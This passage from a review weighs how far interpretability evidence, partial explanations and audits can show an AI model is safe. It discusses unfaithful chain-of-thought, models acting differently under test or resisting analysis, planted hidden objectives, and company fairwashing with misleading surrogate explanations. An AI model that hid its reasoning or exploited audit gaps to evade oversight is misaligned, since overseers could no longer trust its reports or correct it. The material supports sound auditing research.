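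Cammarata's colleagues have tested how well written descriptions predict what neurons do. In 2023, Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before describing them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

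As with the test of Friedman and colleagues' rules, this figure is a poor guide to precision in ordinary text, because few passages there activate any given neuron. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 100, and predictions based on its description are wrong for 5 per cent of those passages and 5 per cent of all others, precision is only 16 per cent.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test. They switched a neuron off, which worsened the model's predictions, and replaced it with activity simulated from the description alone. This restored 73 per cent of the performance that such a replacement could restore. The test covered only strong activations, which the researchers can describe best. They justify this focus with another experiment, in which switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations on each word raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9 per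 cent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by pseudonymous researchers, points out that these sparsity figures come from a single model. That model consists of many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each word, and Tigges and colleagues did not count one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the neurons they kept make up about 18 per cent of the active ones, compared with 7.8 per cent without it. The reply then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, meaning a word or part of a word, to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The table shows the results for the four model families without separate experts.

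| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent), but they have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises. A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model produced a single token would have to cover about 286,000 neurons, even if each had one clear function. The 2.9 per cent is also an average over ordinary text, so the weak activations that researchers discard could matter a great deal in rare situations.

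In November 2026, Anthropic published its own case for using neurons to interpret models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. An overseer relying on such descriptions could know when a neuron is active without knowing what it adds to the output.

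*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. They are therefore most useful to an overseer when there are no labelled examples of the problem.

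### When a circuit is complete

A circuit is meant to explain one behaviour rather than the whole model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes interpretability research as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the model's behaviour. If the proposal fails, they revise it and start again.

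The test's three standard criteria come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In the table, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and K is any group of parts within the circuit. *S* is a score for how strongly the behaviour appears when everything else is switched off.

| Criterion | Requirement | A circuit that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *S*(C) is close to *S*(M) | does not reproduce the behaviour |
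| Completeness | *S*(C without K) is close to *S*(M without K), for every K | leaves out parts that the model can use |
| Minimality | for each part, there is some K such that removing the part as well as K changes *S*(C) noticeably | contains parts that do nothing |

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. With the other heads switched off, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one was 87 per cent as strong as in the full model.

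In the last step of the circuit, a few "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers switched off all the name movers in the full model, they expected the behaviour to disappear, but the score fell by only about 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over the copying. The researchers call these heads backup name movers and included them in the circuit.

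Suppose Wang and colleagues had stopped before finding the backups, with a circuit that scored 85 where the full model scores 100. The circuit would have looked faithful, but switching off the name movers would cut its score to nearly zero and the model's only to 95. That gap of about 95 points would show that the circuit was far from complete. Only a completeness test can reveal missing backups, and a full test is rarely possible because a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million possible groups of parts to switch off. Wang and colleagues tested some of these groups and found that even their final circuit was incomplete.

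Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work. In 2025, Anthropic published a faster method that produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features led to one answer and how strongly each influenced the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure therefore overstates how much of the model's computation had been explained.

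Some of this research has since moved from features to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features, and introduced an automatic method for tracing them. Using neurons removes the autoencoder's error from the diagram, but doesn't by itself show that a circuit includes the backups. Because researchers have lacked a shared standard for judging claims about circuits, Barez and colleagues have proposed a framework with five dimensions.

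### Three accounts of the same small network

Circuits in language models are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The small networks that Barez and colleagues describe, which three teams explained in turn, are easier to check because each learns a single mathematical operation. One task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, which form what mathematicians call a group. The network receives two rearrangements and has to work out the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so a researcher can test the network on every possible input.

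Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. This is a well-known way to do the calculation, and they found evidence of it in the networks' weights and activations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on the same kind of task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the first card to third place. A network can find the answer by working out which families the answer belongs to. Some of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this account, so that evidence was not enough to tell which method the networks used.

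Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that both earlier teams had missed, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025). They also set a stricter test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should help prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. They could not prove anything useful with the two earlier explanations. Their own, the most complete of the three, let them guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for only 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on the five-card task.

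These networks have one hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand perfectly. The researchers could check the network's answers on every possible input, and the first two accounts fitted a good deal of evidence, but those accounts still left out part of the computation. An overseer should expect the first convincing account of a mechanism in a large language model to leave something out too.

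### What written reasoning leaves out

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is much easier to read than a circuit. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes scoring this reasoning separately for legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model assigns both scores, and several leading models of the time scored well on difficult questions.

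Scoring legibility and coverage separately is useful because reasoning can be clear and still skip the decisive step. But coverage here measures the share of steps a reader needs that are written out, and these may differ from the steps the model took. Suppose a model recognises a famous puzzle, recalls the solution and then writes out a flawless derivation. The derivation would get full marks for both legibility and coverage, even though the model didn't use it to find the answer.

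Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer by planting an influence themselves. In an early example, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models towards certain answers, for instance by making "A" the correct choice in every example they showed them. The models often followed the pattern. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers in line with the bias, and only one mentioned it.

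Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that did. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

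These percentages measure recall, the share of known influences that the reasoning mentions. They may be low partly because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. When a problem is too hard to solve in one step, the model has to write out intermediate results, so its reasoning includes at least some of what it relied on. Written reasoning will reveal less as models learn to solve harder problems without it, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2.

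There may also be a limit to what a model can report, however thorough its account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence that models have a limited set of internal representations that they can put into words and use for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Earlier attribution graphs showed an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

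## The argument from "no problem found" to "safe"

Much of what happens inside a language model still has no explanation, but an auditor who reads the explanations available and sees nothing wrong has to advise the overseer anyway. Advice that the model is safe depends on an argument like this:

1. The explanation is precise.
2. It shows nothing harmful.
3. If the model had a harmful mechanism, the mechanism would probably lie in the explained part.
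4. The auditor would recognise it there.
5. Therefore, the model is probably safe.

An auditor can check the claims about precision and harm by studying the explanation, but checking the claim about where a harmful mechanism would lie also requires evidence about the part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

### How much a clean result lowers the risk

Suppose an overseer believes that one in ten models of a certain kind has a serious fault, such as a mechanism for deceiving users. An auditor can explain 30 per cent of such a model's computation, and a fault is equally likely to be in any part of the computation. If the fault is in the explained part, the auditor has a 90 per cent chance of recognising it.

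Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault. It lies in the explained part of 30 of them, and the auditor finds it in 27. The auditor passes the other 973 models, 73 of which are faulty. A model that passes therefore has a 7.5 per cent chance of being faulty, down from 10 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

chance of a fault after a clean result = *p*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *pcs*)

Here *p* is the chance, judged before the audit, that the model has a fault, *c* is the chance that a fault would lie in the explained part, and *s* is the chance that the auditor would recognise it there. The table uses *p* = 10 per cent and *s* = 90 per cent.

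| Chance that a fault would lie in the explained part (*c*) | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 1.1% |

The 30 per cent row matches an example from Barez and colleagues, in which researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and find no deception circuit. On these assumptions, the conclusion that the model is "probably safe" is true, but it was already true before the audit, which raised the chance that the model has no such fault from 90 to 92.5 per cent.

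A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − *cs*, whatever the overseer believed at the start. In this example, an overseer who put the probability of a fault at 1 per cent before the audit would put it at 0.73 per cent afterwards. Two overseers who disagreed about the risk before the audit will disagree almost as much after it.

The formula assumes that the auditor never mistakes a harmless mechanism for a harmful one. If the auditor wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the sound models, 810 of the 900 would pass, along with the same 73 faulty ones, and the chance of a fault after a clean result would be 8.3 per cent. If the auditor flagged 27 per cent of the sound models, the same rate as for the faulty ones, a clean result would not change the estimated chance of a fault.

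### What precision contributes

Precision affects the formula's result only through *s*, because an auditor may not recognise a harmful mechanism from a false account of it. If a poor explanation halved *s* to 45 per cent, the chance of a fault after a clean result would rise from 7.5 to 8.8 per cent.

Once an explanation is fairly precise, making it more precise reduces the risk very little. With *c* at 30 per cent, raising *s* from 90 to 100 per cent lowers the remaining chance of a fault from 7.5 to 7.2 per cent. Doubling *c* to 60 per cent while keeping *s* at 90 per cent lowers it to 4.9 per cent. A developer who has already explained part of a model accurately will usually reduce the risk more by explaining another part than by refining the first explanation.

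High precision does not guarantee a high *s* either. Researchers measure precision on test cases, so a fault that operates only in edge cases may be harder to recognise than the average precision suggests. The 90 per cent used here is an assumption, and researchers can measure the real figure only by planting faults and counting how many of them auditors find.

### Harmful mechanisms that look harmless

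Auditors often can't examine everything in an explanation, so they choose what to look at. In Barez and colleagues' other example, the safety team examined the 1,000 most suspicious-looking features. That would be 0.003 per cent of the 34 million features in Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the team had chosen features at random, its clean result would be nearly worthless.

The team chose features by their labels, which could make *c* far higher than 0.003 per cent. If 60 per cent of deception mechanisms involved a feature with a suspicious label, *c* would be about 60 per cent. But if deception mostly used features with harmless labels, *c* would be close to zero, and examining the next 1,000 features with suspicious labels would hardly help. The value of the search depends on how well the labels predict what features do, which the team would have to test separately.

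A harmful plan may involve no malicious thought. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 essay, a reader imagines one AI system that enslaves people because it believes this is good for them, and another that extracts iron from human blood to make paperclips because it wants to please its owners. An auditor who searched either system for hatred of humans would find none. These examples are fanciful, but a more ordinary model could also do harm while pursuing a goal that looks innocent, such as finishing a task quickly.

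Barez and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder an auditor uses may not work by the model's own method, so it could lack a deception mechanism that the real model has. To compare the two, researchers can replace some internal values in each network with values from another input, then check whether both outputs change in the same way. A good match would make a finding of no problems more informative, but only for the inputs the researchers tried.

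### Why the gaps may not be random

In the first calculation, coverage and *c* were both 30 per cent because a fault was equally likely to be anywhere. Coverage and *c* can differ widely even when an auditor chooses which parts to examine at random. Suppose a harmful mechanism has three separate parts and the auditor has examined 30 per cent of the model. If seeing any one part is enough to reveal the mechanism, the auditor has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, chance of having examined enough. If each part looks harmless alone, so that the auditor must see all three, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. With *s* at 90 per cent, the chance of a fault after a clean result is 4.3 per cent in the first case and 9.8 per cent in the second.

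There are also reasons to expect faults to concentrate in the unexplained part. Explanations tend to do worst on rare cases, as Weiss found with small rules and Korznikov and colleagues found with autoencoders. Serious faults in a finished model probably also occur rarely in use, because the developer would have noticed and corrected a common one.

Suppose an explanation covers 90 per cent of a model's computation, but a fault is ten times as likely to lie in any given piece of the unexplained part as in an equally large piece of the explained part. Then

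*c* = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 47 per cent

and the chance of a fault after a clean result is 6.0 per cent, nearly three times the 2.1 per cent that an overseer would calculate from the coverage figure.

Repeating an audit has a similar problem. Among the 973 models that passed the first audit, 73 were faulty, and in 70 of those the fault lay in the unexplained part. If another auditor used the same explanation and had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the other three faults, the chance of a fault in a model that passed again would fall only from 7.5 to 7.2 per cent. The same problem arises when a developer uses an explanation to find and correct faults during training, then presents the same explanation as evidence that the finished model is safe, because most of the remaining faults are ones it could not have revealed.

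Barez and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable models could learn to resist the methods researchers use to study them, for example by spreading a computation across many components. They compare this with models that recognise when someone is testing them. If models did this, *c* would fall over time while the published coverage stayed the same.

### Explanations chosen to flatter

A company can also choose an explanation because it hides a problem. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied how a company could do this when its model discriminates. They called it *fairwashing*, which they define as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. The company trains a surrogate, a simple model that copies most of a complex model's decisions, and shows it to the auditor as an explanation. The surrogate's fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree,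 is a form of precision.

Suppose a bank's model approves loans for 400 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate built to hide this gap could copy every decision except that it also approves 130 of the women the bank refused. It would then show no gap, yet agree with the real model in 1,870 of 2,000 cases, a fidelity of 93.5 per cent. Its coverage would be 100 per cent because it gives an answer for every applicant, but all 130 of its errors would concern women who were refused loans, the applicants with the most reason to complain.

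A gap is easier to hide when the disadvantaged group is smaller. To hide it completely, a surrogate has to be wrong about a share of cases equal to the gap multiplied by the group's share of the population. If the gap is 13 points and the group is a tenth of the population, that share is 1.3 per cent, so the surrogate could have a fidelity of 98.7 per cent.

A surrogate made of a few readable rules can't choose its mistakes so freely, so Aïvodji and colleagues tested how close it could get. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules with a low value of

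(1 − *β*) × error + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × number of rules

where the error is the share of decisions that the rules get wrong. Raising *β* puts more weight on looking fair, and raising *λ* makes the list shorter. The program produces 50 lists at each setting, and the company can pick the most convenient one.

In one test, the real model used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and its predictions showed a gap of 13 points between men and women. The chosen rules agreed with 90.8 per cent of those predictions but showed a gap of only 5.8 points. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the real model and the least important input to the rules. In a test on re-arrest data, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the rules, but the rules agreed with only 74.8 per cent of the model's predictions,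 which might have made an auditor suspicious.

Fairwashing was even easier when each person received a separate explanation. The researchers looked at 2,634 women for whom the model had predicted a low income and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap of more than 5 points between men and women. For every one of them, LaundryML found rules that gave the same prediction as the model but showed no gap among those matches. Each woman would receive an explanation that was correct in her own case but did not reveal the discrimination.

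### How auditors can detect fairwashing

An auditor can't rely on a surrogate fitted to one group of people failing on another. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity tended to be only slightly lower for new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this further in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four data sets, several kinds of model, and surrogates that showed less than half of the real unfairness. The lowest fidelity was above 81 per cent on one data set and at least 90 per cent on the other three.

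The surrogates usually had similar fidelity for people whose data the company had not used to build them. They often matched other models too. One surrogate that agreed with 95 per cent of a neural network's predictions also agreed with 93 to 95 per cent of those from three other types of model. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading explanation. The researchers conclude that neither high fidelity nor stable fidelity is good evidence that an explanation is honest.

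Comparing the surrogate's gap with the real one doesn't settle the matter either. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved that if the real model is unfair, a surrogate that makes mistakes at the same rates for both groups will show a smaller gap, except in trivial cases. In the loan example, if an honest surrogate correctly reports 90 per cent of the approvals and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the refusals as approvals, for men and women alike, its gap will be 85 per cent of the real one.

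| | Honest surrogate | Dishonest surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Gap between men and women (really 13 points) | 11 points | 0 points |
| Refused men shown as approved | 5% | 0% |
| Refused women shown as approved | 5% | 17.8% |

The two surrogates have almost the same fidelity, but they make mistakes about different people. Shamsabadi and colleagues use this difference in a test called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor calculates the surrogate's error rate for each group and flags the surrogate if the rates differ by more than a set limit. The auditor needs only the surrogate's answers and the decisions people received, so the company doesn't have to hand over its model. In one experiment, halving the gap that a surrogate showed quadrupled the researchers' measure of the difference in error rates.

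Shamsabadi and colleagues then assumed that the company knew about the test and built its surrogate to pass. For one model with a real gap of 21.4 points, a loose limit let the company present a surrogate with no gap. With a stricter limit, the company could not show a gap smaller than 10.7 points. The researchers regard the test as robust because the company could no longer appear fair, but it could still hide half the gap. An auditor can't keep tightening the limit, since honest surrogates also make somewhat different mistakes for different groups.

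Other attacks target methods such as LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificially altered inputs. A model can be built to decide by race for real people but use a harmless detail whenever it receives one of these artificial inputs, so that the explanation shows the harmless detail as the basis for its decisions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence called AXE. AXE takes the detail that an explanation ranks as most important, finds the real people most similar to the person in question in that detail, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person.

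AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones in all ten tests. Of two older measures, which themselves rely on altered inputs, one failed three of the tests and the other failed seven. The tests were fairly easy for AXE, because each model based its decisions on a single forbidden detail. Rawal and colleagues also studied only data in tables, so their results don't show that AXE could expose a misleading account of a language model.

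A developer can train many models and submit the one that looks best, without lying about any single model. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), this can pass most levels of audit. Even an auditor who retrained the model from the code and data would get the same model and see nothing wrong. The paper suggests that developers register in advance their plan for choosing a model, so an auditor can check whether the submitted model came from that plan.

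FRAUD-Detect works only if the auditor already knows which groups to compare. For a language model, a developer could choose which circuits and features to show from a far larger set, and an auditor may not know what kind of harm to look for. If the developer deliberately leaves out the part that contains a fault, *c* is zero even if coverage is high.

### What partial evidence is still worth

A partial explanation can still be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind working on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, used to believe that this research was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he abandons that view but still defends the research as one layer of protection among several.

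The case for looking inside a model is that a deceptive system could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but faking its internal activity seems much harder. Nanda calls this an "isolated demand for rigor" because it holds outside tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no known right answers to check the results against. Proving that something is absent is also extremely hard. Nanda asks whether overseers would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to be sure they hadn't missed a mechanism for deception.

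Tests of behaviour have the same difficulty. For them, *c* is the chance that the tests include an input that would trigger the fault. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda pointed out that models sometimes act differently when someone is testing them. Companies can also cheat in outside tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes how a company can pass a fairness test by changing a few of its model's answers.

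The paper's remedy is to include questions to which the auditor already knows the model's real answer. If the bank had to change 130 of 2,000 answers to hide its gap, and the auditor secretly knew 50 of the real answers, chosen at random, the auditor would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one change. This works only if the bank can't tell which answers the auditor knows.

Combining two imperfect methods can give more assurance than using one if they miss different faults. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a fault, and tests of behaviour catch half of all faults. If the model passes the tests, the chance falls to 5.3 per cent. If the explanation that misses 73 per cent of faults also reveals no problem, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent, provided the two methods miss faults independently. If the explanation catches only faults that the tests also catch, the chance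 stays at 5.3 per cent. Both methods could miss a fault with a rare trigger.

An auditor can also learn more from examining a small part of a model by searching for a particular fault. Examining a random 5 per cent of the model hardly changes the risk. But if the auditor knows enough to choose a 5 per cent that has a 60 per cent chance of containing the fault, a clean result lowers the risk from 10 to 4.9 per cent. Auditors can do such searches with a probe, a small classifier that looks for one kind of thought, such as planning sabotage, in a model's activations. Probes need little enough computation to run while people are using the model. A targeted search worked well in the experiment with insecure code, where the researchers knew what to look for.

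Nanda doubts that probes can provide near-certainty. When a reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* mentioned a deception detector that was 95 to 99 per cent accurate, Nanda replied that it would be shocking if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards methods it can test on measurable tasks.

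Another reader of the 2025 essay argued that overseers don't need to find every mechanism. On this view, a capable model that is close to having the right aims will either help people correct the remaining errors or pretend to while protecting its own goals. Overseers would then only need to know whether the general level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. Widespread deception would leave signs in many parts of a model, so a partial search could well find some. The argument is weaker for a single hidden fault that is almost always inactive.

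A third reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could build a new system from that part alone and leave out the 0.1 per cent that might contain a mechanism for deception. They would then not have to prove that the mechanism was absent from the original. Someone replied that explanations so far account for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Another objected that the reconstructed part could still contain hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of its features, and that many individually sensible mechanisms might combine into something nobody had foreseen.

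## Experiments on whether partial explanations mislead people and auditors

A partial explanation gives false assurance when an overseer doesn't notice how much of the model it leaves out. An overseer who knows that it covers only 5 per cent of the model can allow for the rest. Researchers can test how easily overseers miss such omissions. In some experiments, they show people an explanation and ask them to predict what a model will do. In others, they plant a fault in a model and see whether an auditor finds it.

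### Whether people notice where an explanation stops

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Anchors are rules that apply only when an input meets every listed condition. Each student saw ten of a model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for ten new cases. The student guessed again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. The explanations were anchors for one model and LIME weights for another. Students could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to guess only when very confident.

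Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "perceived coverage" for the share of cases in which students made a guess. The table shows the results for a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The last column is perceived coverage multiplied by the share of guesses that were wrong.

| Explanations seen | Precision of guesses | Perceived coverage | Confident but wrong, as a share of all cases |
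|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 36% |
| One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 0% |
| Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 8% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 8% |

Without an explanation, students were confident in four out of five cases but were right only slightly more often than chance. Seeing one LIME explanation made their guesses more accurate but also made them more confident, so they were still wrong in about 28 per cent of all cases. Students who saw one anchor guessed in fewer than half of the cases and made no mistakes. If half of the students saw anchors for this model, that perfect score is based on only about 56 guesses.

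A second anchor made students more willing to guess, and their precision fell to 87 per cent. At that point, students with anchors made as many confident mistakes as those with LIME, and the students with LIME were right about more of the cases (71 per cent against 54 per cent).

The results for a model that predicts re-arrest were mixed too. After one explanation, students with LIME and students with an anchor were both right in about 98 per cent of their guesses, but the LIME group guessed in 55 per cent of cases and the anchor group in only 25 per cent. After a second explanation, the share of guesses that were right fell to 73 per cent with LIME and 96 per cent with anchors.

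The clearest case of false confidence involved a model that answers questions about a picture. With no explanation, students tried to predict the model's answers to about 40 per cent of the questions and were right 62 per cent of the time. With a LIME explanation, they tried to predict over 70 per cent of the answers but were slightly less accurate. The share of all questions on which they were confident but wrong doubled from 15 to 30 per cent. With an anchor explanation, that share was 2 per cent.

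Low coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mislead people who can see where an explanation stops applying. But the anchors were also more precise than the LIME explanations in most of these tests, so the study can't separate the effect of visible limits from the effect of greater precision. The result may not extend to explanations of a language model's internals, since a feature label such as "web addresses" doesn't show which cases the feature misses.

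### Accurate explanations that leave things out

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, separately varied an explanation's soundness (how truthful each part is) and its completeness (how much of the system it describes). These correspond roughly to precision and coverage.

The researchers built a program that recommends songs and gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, up to eight recommendations each. The program chose artists using 15 listeners whose tastes resembled the participant's, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Sound explanations showed some of the real trees, while unsound ones replaced them with a single rule about one property, such as loudness. Complete explanations showed all 15 listeners and a diagram of the whole process, but incomplete ones showed only five listeners and had no diagram.

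Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct statements about the program and subtracting incorrect ones. Three of the four best scores came from people given explanations that were both sound and complete. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores, yet they trusted their explanations more than people given unsound but complete ones did. One would expect this if accurate details make people overlook what is missing.

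The participants hardly distinguished soundness from completeness. When the researchers asked whether the explanations were accurate (sound) and whether they included all the important information (complete), the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People with sound but incomplete explanations correctly rated them as slightly more sound than complete, but people with complete, unsound explanations wrongly made the same judgment about theirs.

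Some of the results are more reassuring. People with sound explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others, so they did not simply accept what they read. When asked whether the explanations always included every important detail, participants gave an average rating of 13 out of 21, and those with the most sound and complete explanations gave 18. But each group had only four or five people, so one unusual participant could have changed any of these comparisons. The study also measured trust in explanations of song choices, where a mistake does little harm.

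People also filled gaps with guesses. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. One person had read the list several times before asking whether the program took lyrics into account. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem of users inferring incorrect things that an explanation never stated. It proposes pairing explanations that make up for each other's weaknesses.

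Simply adding detail to an explanation may not help. In an experiment from *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who received a detailed explanation all at once did not consistently criticise it better than people who received a summary. Those who could open the details step by step took in much more, and reported no more mental effort than people who read summaries. Users found summaries the most comfortable, but comfort is a poor reason for an overseer to choose them.

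### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand things such as bicycles and tides, which lasts until someone asks them to explain how those things work. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model. They tested 40 people supervised by a moderator and 107 who worked alone online. Most had no practical experience with AI.

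The participants acted as private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. SHAP scores showed how much each detail, such as the number of dependants, had raised or lowered the estimate. For each borrower, the scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's estimate and the average risk, but they don't show how the details interact. At several points, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

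| When participants rated their understanding | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. Online participants answered an average of 2.66 correctly and those with a moderator averaged 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. The explanations may have taught participants something, but far less than they believed.

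Seeing the test results lowered both groups' average ratings, though taking the test had not. The online group's final rating was lower than its rating before seeing any explanation. Overseers of language models seldom get such results, because nobody grades a judgement that a model is safe unless the model later causes harm. Writing down how the model works made the supervised participants noticeably less confident, so asking auditors to do this might slightly reduce overconfidence.

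The experiment doesn't prove that missing information caused the overconfidence. No group received a more complete explanation for comparison, and most people would lower their opinion of their own understanding after getting five out of eight questions wrong. But Chromik and colleagues discuss one cause that would apply to overseers, which is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the whole system works. An auditor with a long list of labelled features could easily make that mistake.

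Explanations may mislead even experts. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to find problems in their data and models.

### How many planted faults auditors find

In a planted-fault audit, researchers give a model a hidden fault and test whether auditors can find it. The share of faults that auditors find is an estimate of *cs*, which determines how much a clean result lowers the risk.

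In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a game in which four teams of people looked for a hidden objective in a language model. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes out of four is about 19 to 99 per cent. People also can't play again once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors, because they can repeat an audit as often as needed.

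Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain situations. One group of models slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

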